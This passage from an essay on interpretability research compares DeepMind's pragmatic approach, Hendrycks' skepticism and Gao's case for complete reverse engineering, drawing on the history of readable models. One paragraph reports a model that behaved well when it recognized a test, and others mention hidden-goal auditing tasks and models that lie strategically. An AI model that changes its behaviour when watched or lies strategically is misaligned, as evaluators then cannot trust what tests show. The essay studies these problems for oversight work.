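Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott doubt that anyone can understand a large network by taking it apart. In a 2025 article they argued that the behaviour of a very complex system may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp, and that researchers should start with higher-level patterns instead of individual parts. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the DeepMind team's statement of its new aims, Hendrycks recalled that he had left interpretability out of his 2021 list of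 unsolved safety problems. He thought the disappointing results had been foreseeable.

The income network, with 12,802 exact rules, is good evidence for them, but a long description doesn't prove that no short one exists. One sentence can replace all the minimal reasons for refusal in the ten-guarantor policy, and intermediate concepts made one of Fürnkranz and colleagues' rule sets far shorter. How short an explanation can be depends on the concepts available, and nobody knows which concepts would be enough for a language model.

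Simon and colleagues also prefer a higher level of description but expect more from it. They believe a mathematical theory of how networks learn is emerging and will predict overall quantities, much as physicists describe a gas without following every molecule. Such a theory might explain how quickly a network learns, but not why it refused a particular loan. They hope it will complement research on features and circuits, which they compare to biology.

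### Judging methods by concrete tasks

The DeepMind team had itself pursued complete reverse engineering. In a December talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained why his team had changed course. They now choose a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first. If asking the model or reading its written reasoning solves the task, they don't need to train an SAE.

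*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how a research team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), judging them by how well they balanced sparsity against reconstruction. The team blames these measures for its slow progress. Some designs scored better, but nobody could say what a given reconstruction error meant for understanding. The team learned more by testing a prediction. It had expected classifiers built on a few SAE features to cope better with unfamiliar kinds of text, but they mostly did not.

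In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognizing tests and behaved well when it noticed one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic calculated a direction for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activity, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method. The researchers found that the 0% rate was misleading without knowing how the model recognized a test.

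This position agrees closely with the user studies. SAE researchers repeated the mistake that Pazzani had complained about in rule learning when they treated a small number of active features as a sign of interpretability. Some of the team's tasks test understanding directly. In one task the team recommends, some researchers train a model to pursue a hidden goal, and others who don't know the goal try to find it.

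The pneumonia project shows how a task can mislead. The network that best predicted who would die would have been dangerous for deciding whom to send home. The DeepMind team recognizes this risk and gives the example of a lie detector that catches only open admissions such as "I should lie now". Such a detector would do very well on a benchmark but miss a model that lies strategically. The team's answer is to keep looking for ways in which a method could succeed at the task without serving the real goal.

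### The case for complete understanding

Leo Gao, who led the work on weight-sparse networks at OpenAI, defends the more ambitious goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He thinks researchers have given up on it too soon, and his reason is that they keep finding simpler circuits that pass strict tests of faithfulness. He argues that knowing a model's mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on, especially when different explanations fit the same behaviour. He compares this to debugging a program, where a programmer can either print a few values and guess or step through the calculation and see which assumptions were wrong. He also expects knowledge of why a method works to carry over better to future models, which may be very different from today's.

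The asthma rule is probably the strongest historical argument for his side. Nobody had made it a task to find misleading treatment effects in the records, and the researchers noticed the problem only because they read a surprising rule. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a corresponding weakness in their automated researchers, which have nothing to improve if a failure is new or rare and nobody has written a test for it. The DeepMind team partly accepts the point. It still recommends SAEs for discovering things nobody was looking for, and calls complete reverse engineering one bet among several.

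But the asthma case doesn't show that complete understanding was necessary. One readable rule was enough to alert people to the problem, though the same rule list didn't include the similar patterns for heart disease and chest pain. Complete reverse engineering would presumably have found all three. On present evidence, it is doubtful that anyone could do that for a language model, since no one had an account that a person could take in as a whole even for the layer of OthelloGPT with 913 well-described neurons. Gao's circuits are easier to read one at a time, but he would need to show that people can also combine them.

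A commenter on the DeepMind post objected to the demand for a visible payoff, writing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, least of all within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, which criticizes the new approach, concedes that a long-term bet on understanding is hard to defend when people expect dangerous AI soon.

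The history of readable models supports neither commenter completely. Michie's group could check its chess trees against the right answers, which resembles the DeepMind team's advice. But that check measured accuracy, so every correct tree passed, whether or not people could use it. Because they cared about understanding for its own sake, Michie and Shapiro asked whether people could use the trees, and the researchers who later tested this had to invent new tasks.
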